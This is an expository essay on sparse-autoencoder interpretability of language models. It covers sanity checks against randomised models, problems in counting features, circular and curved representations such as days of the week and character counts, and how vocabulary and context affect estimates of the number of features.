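The evidence at level 2 is partial because, with a correlation of 0.74, the best straight-line prediction of the score from this latent accounts for only 0.74², or about 55%, of the score's variance. Other latents that respond to Arabic would account for some of the rest. At level 4, Bricken and colleagues replaced all the MLP activations with their reconstructions and kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP block provides. That result is for all 4,096 latents together, so it is little evidence about any one of them.

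Evidence for a high level doesn't always support the lower ones. For example, pushing the activations along a direction that is only close to the right one may still change behaviour as expected, which would support level 5 without level 3. Joshi and colleagues make a related point about refusal. If changing some activations makes a model refuse a request, this shows that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the model normally refuses this way, or that the same change would work against a new trick for getting round its safeguards. They also note that a description of when a latent is active, however accurate, is evidence only of association.

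### Models that have learned nothing

Such descriptions are still the most common evidence because they are easy to produce. In automated interpretability, a language model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active, and the latent's score is the accuracy of these predictions. Computing the score for something that cannot contain learned features is a good way to check how strong this evidence is.

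Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their one-layer model, which kept the same numbers but destroyed the structure training had produced. They then fitted a dictionary to the shuffled model. Many of the dictionary's latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of code or mathematical text that the team could not sensibly interpret. The team concluded that training produces richer structure than the text alone would.

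The difference is harder to see in larger models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained and randomised versions of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Randomised versions of the smallest model got relatively low interpretability scores, in line with the 2023 result, but for the largest model, the scores of the randomised and trained versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, so the scoring procedure does not give everything a high score.

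The contrast with the noise suggests an explanation. A randomised network still gives the same token a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent that is accurately described as "the word span", but that reflects only the input and no learned computation. Heap and colleagues found some support for this when they measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in the randomised ones latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

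So a high average score is not evidence that a dictionary has found anything the model learned. The case for the Arabic-script and Golden Gate Bridge latents still holds, because it also rests on their sensible effects on the output. A randomised model predicts text too badly for its latents to have such effects. Some scores do separate trained models from random ones. Shi and colleagues report a study by Karvonen and colleagues of transformers trained on the moves of chess games, which allowed latents to be checked against the actual position on the board. Latents from the trained model scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, and latents from a randomised model scored 0.01. The position of a piece usually depends on many earlier moves, so a latent tied to one token helps little with this task.

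Experiments that intervene on a model need the same kind of control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which causal methods produced explanations for random networks, and in which exhaustive searches of toy models found many incompatible explanations. It also cites a case in which researchers replaced part of an activation and got the effect they expected, but through a different pathway than they had assumed.

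### Random directions in a trained model

Another control keeps the trained model but uses random directions. Shi and colleagues warn that the texts that activate a random direction most strongly can still support a confident description of it.

One possible reason is that the model places similar texts near each other, so the texts farthest along almost any direction have something in common. Whatever the cause, a common theme among the strongest examples is not enough to single out one direction over another. This objection applies less to evidence from the whole range of activity, which Bricken and colleagues used for the Arabic-script latent.

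Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to whole dictionaries. They trained autoencoders on the small model Gemma-2-2B while restricting what the autoencoders could learn. One version fixed the decoder directions, which rebuild the activations, at random values. Another, called soft-frozen, let each direction turn no more than about 37 degrees from its random starting point (a cosine of at least 0.8). A third fixed the encoder instead. On automated interpretability, the restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 and ordinary ones 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5. The restricted dictionaries also scored close to ordinary ones on detecting named concepts from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72), such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

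These near-ties come from different versions of the dictionary. The score for editing facts is from the soft-frozen version, and it drops to about 0.56 when the decoder directions are fully fixed. A soft-frozen latent can still learn a good deal about where a feature lies, because its direction only has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. At that limit, it can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting point (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, so little of this freedom seems necessary.

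A more basic reason for caution about the interpretability scores is that they test descriptions of when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder. The encoder was free to learn in both versions that restricted the decoder, so these descriptions could be accurate even if the decoder directions were nearly arbitrary. When the encoder was fixed at random instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The experiment shows convincingly that the usual scores hardly test the decoder directions, which researchers often treat as the features. It doesn't show that the autoencoders learned nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a judgment of the method. Shi and colleagues point to another test, which required editing a few latents to change which person's name GPT-2 gave at the end of a sentence. Random decoder directions did markedly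 worse than trained ones on this test.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested identification, the third level, on artificial data. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and fitted dictionaries with exactly 3,200 latents. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real text, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth found 43%. The directions they found were almost all among the most common. So a dictionary can have the right number of latents and reconstruct the data fairly well even when most of its latents match no feature.

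### An attempt at reproduction

The Claude models are not open to outside researchers, so Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with publicly available dictionaries, to try to reproduce the main results of Templeton and colleagues. They reproduced the basic results. A latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and it was more active the more closely a sentence concerned coffee. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

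Other labels were wrong. A latent labelled "references to coffee" activated on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". Another latent, supposedly for Morocco, also activated on "morsel" and "morals". One labelled as concerning drinks, particularly wine and coffee, did not activate on the word "coffee" by itself but did on "cup of poison". Another had a label that mentioned climate change, but it activated on more than 96% of all tokens.

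Even reasonable labels did not reliably tell latents apart. One layer had five latents with labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to match each label. Only two of the five lists produced the strongest response in their intended latent. Steering was also unreliable. When a tennis latent was strengthened slightly, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only when the latent was strengthened further.

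Ronge and colleagues did not have the resources for a representative sample, so we cannot estimate from these examples what proportion of labels are wrong. Most of the examples are also stronger evidence against the labels than against the latents. The "coff" latent was active on a definite set of inputs and had a matching effect on the output, so it passes the same kinds of test as the Arabic-script latent. It is a reasonable candidate for a feature, though not for a coffee feature. The steering result for tennis is more troubling, because forcing a latent on is supposed to be the independent check on its description.

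### Why the doubts carry over to counts

Testing a latent as carefully as the Arabic-script latent takes a lot of work. Even rating interpretability by hand, which is simpler, was so slow that Bricken and colleagues rated only 162 latents and neurons. Counting features among millions of latents requires an automatic score, usually applied to a sample, with the result extended to the rest.

A little algebra shows what happens when the score is a weak test. Let t be the share of latents that are features. If the test passes a fraction s of the features and a fraction r of everything else, the overall pass rate is

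p = ts + (1 − t)r, and therefore t = (p − r)/(s − r).

Suppose that a test passes 90% of the latents that are features (s = 0.90) and 85% of those that are not (r = 0.85), which is roughly in line with the random controls. An overall pass rate of 88% then implies that 60% of the latents are features, while a pass rate of 87% implies 40%. In a dictionary of a million latents, that one percentage point changes the count of features by 200,000. If r were 0.10, it would change the count by only 12,500. In practice the count is even less certain, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features from which to measure s and r.

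A better test would remove some false positives, but it would not find features that have no latent, like the rarer directions in the artificial data. It also would not settle how to count overlapping latents. Ronge and colleagues found over 150 latents with "coffee" in their labels across Llama's 32 layers, and many of those could be real patterns that the model uses. Even in the one-layer model, Arabic script had a main latent, another for "al-", and another for the first part of a split character. All three might pass every test in this section, and it would still be unclear whether to count them as one feature or three.

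## Is a feature always a single direction?

We could more easily decide how many features the three Arabic latents correspond to if we knew that every feature lies along a single direction. Sparse autoencoders are designed on this assumption, which is part of a broader view called the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers state that hypothesis in more than one way. Since 2024, they have found quantities, such as the day of the week, that a model seems to store on a circle or a curve.

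### Storing and reading

Garg and colleagues separate two claims within the hypothesis. Linear representation concerns how a layer stores features. It requires the activation vector for a text to be the sum of the features' representation vectors, weighted by the features' values:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Linear accessibility concerns how later layers can read the features. It requires a probe vector bᵢ for each feature such that the dot product bᵢ · x is within a small error of zᵢ. Elhage and colleagues had treated the second claim as a consequence of the first.

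Both claims hold in the earlier example, where a layer stored "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). If the same layer also stores a third feature, "outdoors", along (0, 1), the activation vector is still an exact weighted sum, so linear representation still holds. But the cat probe that avoids interference from happy, (1, −0.75), now gives a value for cat that is 0.75 too low whenever outdoors has value 1. No cat probe can avoid interference from both happy and outdoors, because only the zero vector is perpendicular to both of their directions.

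The activation vector may still contain the information. If only one of the three features is active at a time, the vector points along one of three known directions, and checking which one identifies the feature and its value exactly. This check is nonlinear. Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, with two features in one dimension. Suppose the layer stores x = z₁ − z₂, and the two features are rarely active together. A ReLU applied to x recovers the first feature almost perfectly, and a ReLU applied to −x recovers the second. A linear reading can only multiply x by a constant, so it leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

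Garg and colleagues prove that the gap persists in wide layers, where linear reading needs more width than the best nonlinear methods do for the same features. But neither claim determines what counts as one feature. For example, the days of the week could count as one, two or seven items in the list z₁ to z_m.

### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some features need more than one dimension. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers, rather than a single number, to each input on which it is active. Under this definition alone, anyone could combine two unrelated features and call the result a two-dimensional feature. To exclude such cases, they call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into parts that are statistically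 independent, or into parts that are never active together. They give latitude and longitude as an example of the first kind and dog breeds as an example of the second.

A circle cannot be split in either way. A point at angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), which are not independent because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. They are not alternatives either, since both are non-zero at most angles. Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores that measure how close a set of points is to being reducible.

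The researchers looked for candidates by grouping sparse-autoencoder latents with similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group, and the months did in another. GPT-2-small also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups in that model, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on the two scores combined. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye, and they say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable groups.

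A model could contain a circle without ever using it. Engels and colleagues tested this with 49 problems about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the day problems and 125 of the month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles but solved only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would (7 and 12).

In the two larger models, the team then moved the activation at the day's token from one day's point on the circle to another's, and set the rest of that activation to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day, so the circle is enough to represent the day. But the experiment removed anything else in the activation that might also represent the day, so it doesn't show that the model normally relies on the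 circle alone. A 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using that circle for the calculation.

All of this is consistent with linear representation as Garg and colleagues define it, because the layer can store a day as (cos θ)u + (sin θ)v, a weighted sum of two perpendicular directions u and v. Engels and colleagues accept this and present their view as a stricter version of the usual one. They object to treating the cosine and the sine as two features when neither means much without the other.

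### Is anything stored between Monday and Tuesday?

If the circle represents time continuously, points between two days should mean something. Engels and colleagues found some sign of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and came to doubt that they represent time. Changing the clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When the researchers pushed the activation up to halfway to the next day, on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the model's predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction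 outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Activations from ordinary web text did not fill the gaps between the days either. Activations for the same day varied a great deal with the preceding words, but most of that variation moved all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shared variation, the activations formed seven clusters. They conclude that the days behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle, and caution that this may not extend to continuous quantities like colour.

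### A curve for counting characters

Character counts offer a better case for a curved feature, because the model has to calculate with them. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict these line breaks, a model has to know how many characters the current line contains, although its input doesn't include the length of each token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose they wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

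A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, so it accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the count. But when the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. The two results are compatible. On a spiral staircase, you can tell how far you have climbed from your height alone, even though you also move around the center. A successful linear probe therefore shows that a quantity can be read along a direction, but not that the model stores it along only that direction.

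Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single direction would work badly for the model. First, 150 counts along one direction would either be too close together to tell apart or need some activations to be far larger than others. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line width, and an attention block compares quantities using dot products. The dot product of two numbers is just their product, so a line with 45 characters out of 50 would give 2,250 and one with 45 out of 60 would give 2,700, even though the second has more room left.

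Angles work better. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model stored the count i and the width w as points on a unit circle, with 2 degrees per character. Their dot product would be cos(2(w − i)°), which is highest when the line is exactly full. If the model's weights first rotate the count forward by 10 degrees, the dot product is highest when the line has five characters left. Gurnee and colleagues found parts of the attention block that rotate the model's actual curve in this way, each by a different offset. Together, these parts estimate the remaining space.

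The curve also affects the model's output. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the team replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for other character counts, which was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing that part substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

### Circles from correlated features

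A circle can also arise from features that are one-dimensional by construction. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder on passages from Wikipedia. Its input was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which common words a passage contained, so "January" was one feature and "February" another. The autoencoder had to compress this list into 1,000 numbers and rebuild it. The directions it learned for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

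The cause was correlation between the words, since passages that mention January are more likely to mention December or February than August. When a network has too few dimensions to keep every word's direction separate, it can give correlated words overlapping directions, so that the presence of one helps to reconstruct the other. The interference that earlier sections treated as an error is then partly useful. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed that correlated features sometimes merge in their toy networks, but they had no general explanation for it.

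The circle disappears when the features have enough dimensions. Prieto and colleagues showed this most clearly with twelve artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle. The features formed a circle when compressed into fewer than six dimensions, and opposite pairs when given between six and ten. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others. On this account, the months are twelve features that happen to share a small space, whereas Engels and colleagues would count them as one feature.

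Prieto and colleagues contrast such features, which represent whether something is present, with features that represent a value, such as an angle or a map coordinate. They trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that the data contained no correlations between cities. A map of the country still appeared in the network's activations. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the two map coordinates in the activations, and to 22% when they removed those coordinates.

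This suggests ways to tell the two apart. A circle that comes from compression should follow correlations in the data and weaken in wider networks, while one that holds a value should persist even if the correlations change or the network gets wider, because the task requires it. Points between the known values should affect the computation only if the model is storing a value.

By these standards, the evidence for the days is mixed. Words for days probably have correlations of their own, and the interventions by Engels and colleagues don't settle the question, because seven separate detectors in one plane would respond in the same way. Seven days equally spaced around a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so a reading along Tuesday's direction is 1 on Tuesday and 0.62 on Monday or Wednesday, and a threshold of 0.8 would pick out Tuesday alone. The results from Gupta and colleagues fit this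 description of separate detectors well. The character count looks more like a single value, because the model rotates the whole curve to compare it with the line width. But Gurnee and colleagues produced a similar curve by packing many separate vectors into a few dimensions while keeping neighbours close together, so "one value" and "many separate features" may partly describe the same thing.

### How latents cover a curve

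Whichever account is right, a sparse autoencoder has to describe the curve with straight directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how it does so, where a "manifold" is a smooth curve or surface. The most compact solution, called capture, uses a fixed group of latents, as many as the dimensions the curve occupies, and combines them in different amounts for different points. In shattering, the other extreme, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve and is inactive elsewhere. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents overlap and partly duplicate one another.

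The team trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined curves for quantities such as temperature, colour and the year. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied, which is the pattern of dilution. For years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they activated once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A person who read the label of just one of these latents would have little reason to suspect a curve.

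The training favours many latents even when a few could reconstruct a feature perfectly. For example, three latents can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 if two may be active at once. Three is the minimum because amounts cannot be negative. But the sparsity penalty grows with the latents' total activity, and adding latents lowers that total. At a point halfway between two neighbouring latents, the total is 2 with three evenly spaced latents, 1.41 with four and 1.005 with 32. If only one latent may be active at a time and the error must stay below 10% of the radius, each latent can cover 5.7 degrees on either side, so the circle needs 32.

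| What one counts | The circle | Character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Curves | 1 | 1 |
| Coordinates | 2 | 6 |
| Latents | 3, or 32 with one active at a time | 10 |
| Distinct values | No limit | 150 |

The ten latents in the last column come from a dictionary of ten million. Two or three are active at a time, and together they reconstruct the curve closely. Gurnee and colleagues found latents covering much the same ranges in dictionaries of three sizes, so a larger dictionary does not always divide a curve into smaller ranges, though some latents did split by line width.

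How much curves affect the total depends on how common they are. If a layer has 10,000 ordinary features and 1,000 circles, it has 11,000 features when each circle counts once, 12,000 when each coordinate counts, and 42,000 when each circle takes up 32 latents. Correcting a count of latents requires knowing which ones belong to the same curve. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by similarity of direction, but this method did poorly when Bhalla and colleagues tested it on three known curves. Grouping latents by statistics of which ones are active together did better and also revealed a new curve, for the degree of measurement error in scientific text, but Bhalla and colleagues regard such grouping as a workaround. The real proportion of curves is also unknown. Engels and colleagues could interpret only a few of their groups, while Bhalla and colleagues found curves readily, but in concepts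 they had chosen because those concepts vary continuously.

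## How many features would the words and contexts of a language call for?

The number of latents that cover a curve depends on how finely the dictionary divides it, and the same problem arises with ordinary words. A model could have one feature for "the", or a separate one for "the" in every kind of text. This choice affects the total so much that researchers can learn something by starting from the language and working out what a model would have to represent to predict it.

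A token feature responds to one token wherever it appears. A context feature responds to a kind of text, such as DNA sequences, whichever tokens it contains. A token-in-context feature responds to one token in one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematics or "<" in HTML. Bricken and colleagues were surprised by how many token-in-context latents they found in their one-layer model.

### Adding or multiplying

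Suppose a vocabulary has V tokens and texts come from C contexts. In a combined code, "the" in a physics text activates one feature for "the" and another for physics, so the model needs V + C features. In a dedicated code, each pair of a token and a context has its own feature, such as one for "the" in physics, so the model needs V × C features. With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 contexts, the combined code needs 51,000 features and the dedicated code needs 50 million.

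People who designed features by hand faced the same choice. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, discusses models that predict the next word by adding up scores from chosen features, such as the identity of the previous word and of the word before it. A designer can add a feature for each pair of words, which makes the model more expressive but greatly increases the number of features. The tutorial also mentions grouping similar words into classes and giving each class one feature, which requires fewer features.

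The vocabulary size, V, is easy to find for any real model. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the tokenizer for Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus, has 100,278. *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (Yu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) puts the vocabularies of advanced models at up to a few hundred thousand tokens. The table shows the arithmetic for these sizes, with 300,000 as a round figure for the largest. The 1,000 contexts are an assumption for illustration.

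| Vocabulary | V | V + C | V × C | Possible two-token phrases (V²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 51,257 | 50 million | 2.5 billion |
| Dolma 3 | 100,278 | 101,278 | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Large current vocabulary | 300,000 | 301,000 | 300 million | 90 billion |

Bricken and colleagues mention that token-in-context features might form a two-dimensional family, with the token as one dimension and the context as the other, but they give no value for C and no total. There is no agreed list of contexts to count. Mathematics contains algebra, which contains group theory, and a text can be both in German and about physics. If the 1,000 contexts are combinations of 20 languages and 50 topics, a model could represent them with 70 features, one for each language and one for each topic.

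V is also a less reliable basis for an estimate than it looks, because engineers choose it. Yu and colleagues note that current vocabularies range from a few dozen tokens to hundreds of thousands. A model that reads text one character at a time has a tiny V but still has to handle the same words.

Counting words instead of tokens gives much larger numbers that depend on the language. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) reports 3.1 million distinct words, over 40% of which occurred only once, in 2.6 billion words of books from Project Gutenberg. In 1.8 billion words of tweets, it reports 2.8 million distinct words for English and 13.3 million for Turkish, which builds long words out of many meaningful parts. A model of Turkish seems unlikely to need almost five times as many word features, since it could represent the parts and combine them, using the combined code at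 a smaller scale.

### Phrases and how often they recur

A feature could also respond to a phrase. One latent in the one-layer model predicted the "19" in "COVID-19". In the larger dictionaries, a series of latents followed the wording of a disclaimer common in open-source software licences, and the model seemed to have memorised the disclaimer.

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ possible phrases of n tokens. For the Dolma 3 vocabulary, this gives 10 billion phrases of two tokens and about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) of three. Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), who use this vocabulary in *The COUNT*, point out that representing every phrase separately quickly becomes intractable.

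Hardly any of the phrases that a vocabulary allows ever occur. *Maximum Entropy Modeling Toolkit*, a 1990s guide to language-modelling software, gives figures for a corpus of recorded conversations. Its vocabulary of 22,511 words allows 11.4 trillion three-word sequences. A program that predicts the third word from the first two could encounter 507 million different pairs, but the 1.4-million-word corpus contained only 234,009.

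A phrase that occurs only once also doesn't call for a feature, because the feature would not help the model predict anything else. *Infini-gram* (2024) estimates that a corpus of five trillion tokens contains at least two quadrillion distinct sequences, because nearly every long passage is unique. The useful number is therefore how many phrases recur.

Yu and colleagues counted how often phrases of two to five tokens occur in a corpus. The ten million most common phrases each occurred at least 21,956 times, and the billion most common at least 70 times. Nobody knows how many repetitions a model needs to learn a feature. If 70 is enough, the corpus could support a billion phrase features, which is far more than V × C in the table but a tiny fraction of the possible phrases.

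The same team showed the effect of too few repetitions by training small models with vocabularies of different sizes on 100 million tokens of text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 97.6% of the tokens' vectors received more than 100 updates during training. With two million, only 7.3% did, and the model's predictions were worse. The average token in the larger vocabulary occurs 50 times in that much text, so most of the vectors could not have received 100 updates.

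Pairs of tokens and contexts also have to recur. Suppose "the" is one token in 20, a rare token is one in ten million, and physics makes up a thousandth of all text. If tokens are spread evenly over contexts, "the" in physics occurs five million times in the 100 billion tokens used to train the one-layer model, and the rare token in physics occurs ten times. In the eight billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used to train their autoencoders, "the" in physics would occur 400,000 times and the rare pair less than once on average. An autoencoder could therefore easily miss a pair that occurred in the model's training data. Separate latents for separate contexts should appear first for common words.

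### "The" and "P" in the one-layer model

Common words had many latents for different contexts. In one dictionary of between 16,384 and 131,072 latents, more than a hundred responded mainly to "the". The researchers saw the same pattern with "a", "of" and punctuation such as full stops, and say they had not expected it.

They followed one case through dictionaries of different sizes. In the smallest, with 512 latents, one latent responded most strongly to "the" in mathematical prose. It raised the scores of words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" as the next token. In a dictionary with 16,384 latents, they found narrower versions:

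- "the" in machine learning, which favoured "dataset" and "classifier"
- "the" in abstract algebra and topology, which favoured "quotient" and "subgroup"
- "the" in gravitation and field theory, which favoured "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

The general latent also responded to "this" and to adjectives such as "special", which often come before a noun in the same kind of text. A more accurate description might be that it detected places where a mathematical noun phrase was about to continue. If many latents are like this, the V in V × C should be the number of classes of tokens that have similar continuations, which is much smaller than the vocabulary.

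The tokenizer splits some words after their first letter, so "Pattern" can become "P" and "attern". In a small dictionary, one latent was active on every "P" that began a word and on nothing else. This made little sense as a feature of the MLP block, because the residual stream carries the token's own vector straight to the output, and the model can learn from that which tokens usually follow "P". In a larger dictionary, the researchers found many latents for "P", each active in a different context and with a different effect on the next token. They concluded that the model never had a general "P" feature in the MLP block, and that the small dictionary had merged several narrower ones.

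We can't get a total by multiplying the hundred latents for "the" by the size of the vocabulary. If each of 50,000 tokens had a hundred latents, there would be five million, about 38 times as many as in the largest dictionary the team trained. Most tokens are also too rare to recur in a hundred contexts.

### A habit of the autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues consider two explanations for the token-in-context latents. The first is that the model uses a combined code and the autoencoder turns it into a dedicated one. The sparsity penalty encourages this, as in the second section, where it favoured latents for red cubes over separate ones for red and cube. If this explanation is right, a better method applied to the same model would find fewer and more general features.

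The penalty can also favour tokens over richer patterns. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses this for text in which a model reasons step by step and a word such as "wait" recurs alongside the reasoning. Even if the dictionary contains all the directions needed for a perfect reconstruction, the penalty can preserve the word and remove the rest of the pattern.

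Suppose, for example, that the dictionary's directions are perpendicular and the penalty's constant λ is 0.2. The best amounts are then 0.1 lower than they would be without the penalty, and any amount of 0.1 or less becomes zero. A word with strength 1 along one direction keeps a strength of 0.9. A pattern of the same overall length, spread evenly over 100 directions, has an amount of only 0.1 along each, so it disappears. The paper presents its analysis as motivation for experiments, not as proof that real autoencoders behave this way.

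A simpler reason for latents to follow tokens is that activation vectors in GPT-2 small are often very similar to those the model would compute from the last few tokens alone, according to *Tokenized SAEs infusing per token biases*, a post on LessWrong. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild much of a vector by recognising those tokens. But they don't predict the next token nearly as well as the full vector does, so the part that is easiest to reconstruct leaves out much of the information the model uses for prediction.

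The post proposes giving the autoencoder a lookup table with one entry for each token, so that its latents don't have to represent the token. In effect, this supplies the V token features in advance. The post also reports that about 24% of the latents in one later layer of GPT-2 did not respond to any short phrase, so an estimate based on tokens and phrases would miss them.

### A need of the model

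The other explanation is that the model itself uses dedicated features because they improve its predictions. Bricken and colleagues think this is likely true to some extent. In a one-layer model, features affect the scores of the next token by simple addition. With a combined code, the feature for "the" raises the scores of words that follow "the", the feature for physics raises the scores of words common in physics, and the model can only add the two effects. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics text can predict the next token more precisely.

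Adding scores multiplies odds, and an example with invented numbers shows the limitation. Suppose that in ordinary text the odds of "Lagrangian" against some other token are 1 to 10,000. A preceding "the" doubles these odds, and a physics context multiplies them by 50. A combined code must therefore multiply them by 100, predicting odds of 1 to 100. If the real odds after "the" in physics are 1 to 10, the prediction is ten times too low. A dedicated feature can correct it by adding ln 10, or about 2.3, to the score of "Lagrangian". If the real odds are 1 to 100, the sum is already right and no dedicated feature is needed.

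On this argument, a model needs V + C features plus one for each pair whose effects do not simply add, so the total could be anywhere between the two extremes. The lists of favoured words don't show how many such pairs there are. "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" are nouns that are common in physics, so they would also rank near the top of the lists if the latent were only the sum of a "the" feature and a physics feature. A better test would be to check whether the latent raises their scores by more than the two general features do together.

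The argument is also strongest for a model with one layer. In a deeper model, the residual stream could carry "the" and physics separately through many layers, and a late MLP block could combine them just before the output. The number of features might then be close to V + C in most layers and much larger in a few.

Experiments suggest that a model predicts text better when vectors dedicated to particular phrases are added to its input. Yu and colleagues gave a model with one billion weights access to a billion phrase vectors, and it predicted text slightly better than a model with 1.9 billion weights and no phrase vectors. However, a second network computed each vector from the tokens in the phrase, so the vectors were not independent, and phrases with similar wording could share what that network had learned.

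Other designs also avoid giving every phrase its own representation. In *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), different phrases can share an entry in a table of vectors, and the model averages the entries for the current phrases with the ordinary vector for the token. Magnusson and colleagues look up which tokens most often follow a phrase in the training corpus and add together the model's existing output vectors for those tokens, weighted by frequency, so the model doesn't have to learn any phrase vectors. Ordinary models needed 46–89% more computation to predict text as well as models using this method. A combination of a few token vectors therefore provides much of the benefit of knowing a phrase, even when there are far too many phrases for each to have its own vector.

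### "Die" in German and English

Separate features for different contexts make more sense for some tokens than for "the". In German, "die" is a form of the definite article, while in English it is a verb or the singular of "dice". The German and English words share almost nothing but their spelling, so a general "die" feature would have very little to represent. "The" is the same word in physics and mathematics, and the two uses differ mostly in the nouns that follow.

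Bricken and colleagues took this example from earlier research on neurons, which had found one neuron for "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans. That research did not use an autoencoder, so an autoencoder's penalty cannot explain the separate neurons. But the models had a modified activation function, intended to make neurons easier to interpret, which may have encouraged the neurons to specialise.

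Gemma 2 2B, a model with many layers, has similar latents. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents with labels written by language models, labels one in layer 16 "definite articles in German". A second automatic label for the same latent lists examples including both the English phrase "die cuts" and "Die Naturwissenschaften" (the natural sciences). If that label is right, the latent responds at least partly to spelling. The label for another latent, in layer 3, covers various forms of both the definite and the indefinite article in German. That latent would represent a class of tokens in one context, so a dictionary that included it might not need a separate latent for each of "der", "die", "das" and "ein".

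### One direction for every token

Researchers have also constructed directions from the vocabulary instead of finding them with an autoencoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from a team at Anthropic, assigns one direction to every token in the vocabulary at each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The direction for a token measures how strongly an activation vector disposes the model to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text.

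To calculate the directions for a layer, the team worked out how a small change in its activation vector at one token would alter the final vectors at that token and all later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. If u is the vector that the model uses to compute the score of a token from its final activation, the reading for that token on an earlier activation x is

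u · (Jx).

Averaging over many prompts picks out the model's general readiness to use a word, rather than how the word is used in one particular prompt.

This method gives exactly V directions per layer by construction, so that number is not a finding about the model, even though it exceeds the layer's width. How the model uses the directions is more informative. Only about 25 were meaningfully active at once, and a combination of that many accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the model represents lies elsewhere.

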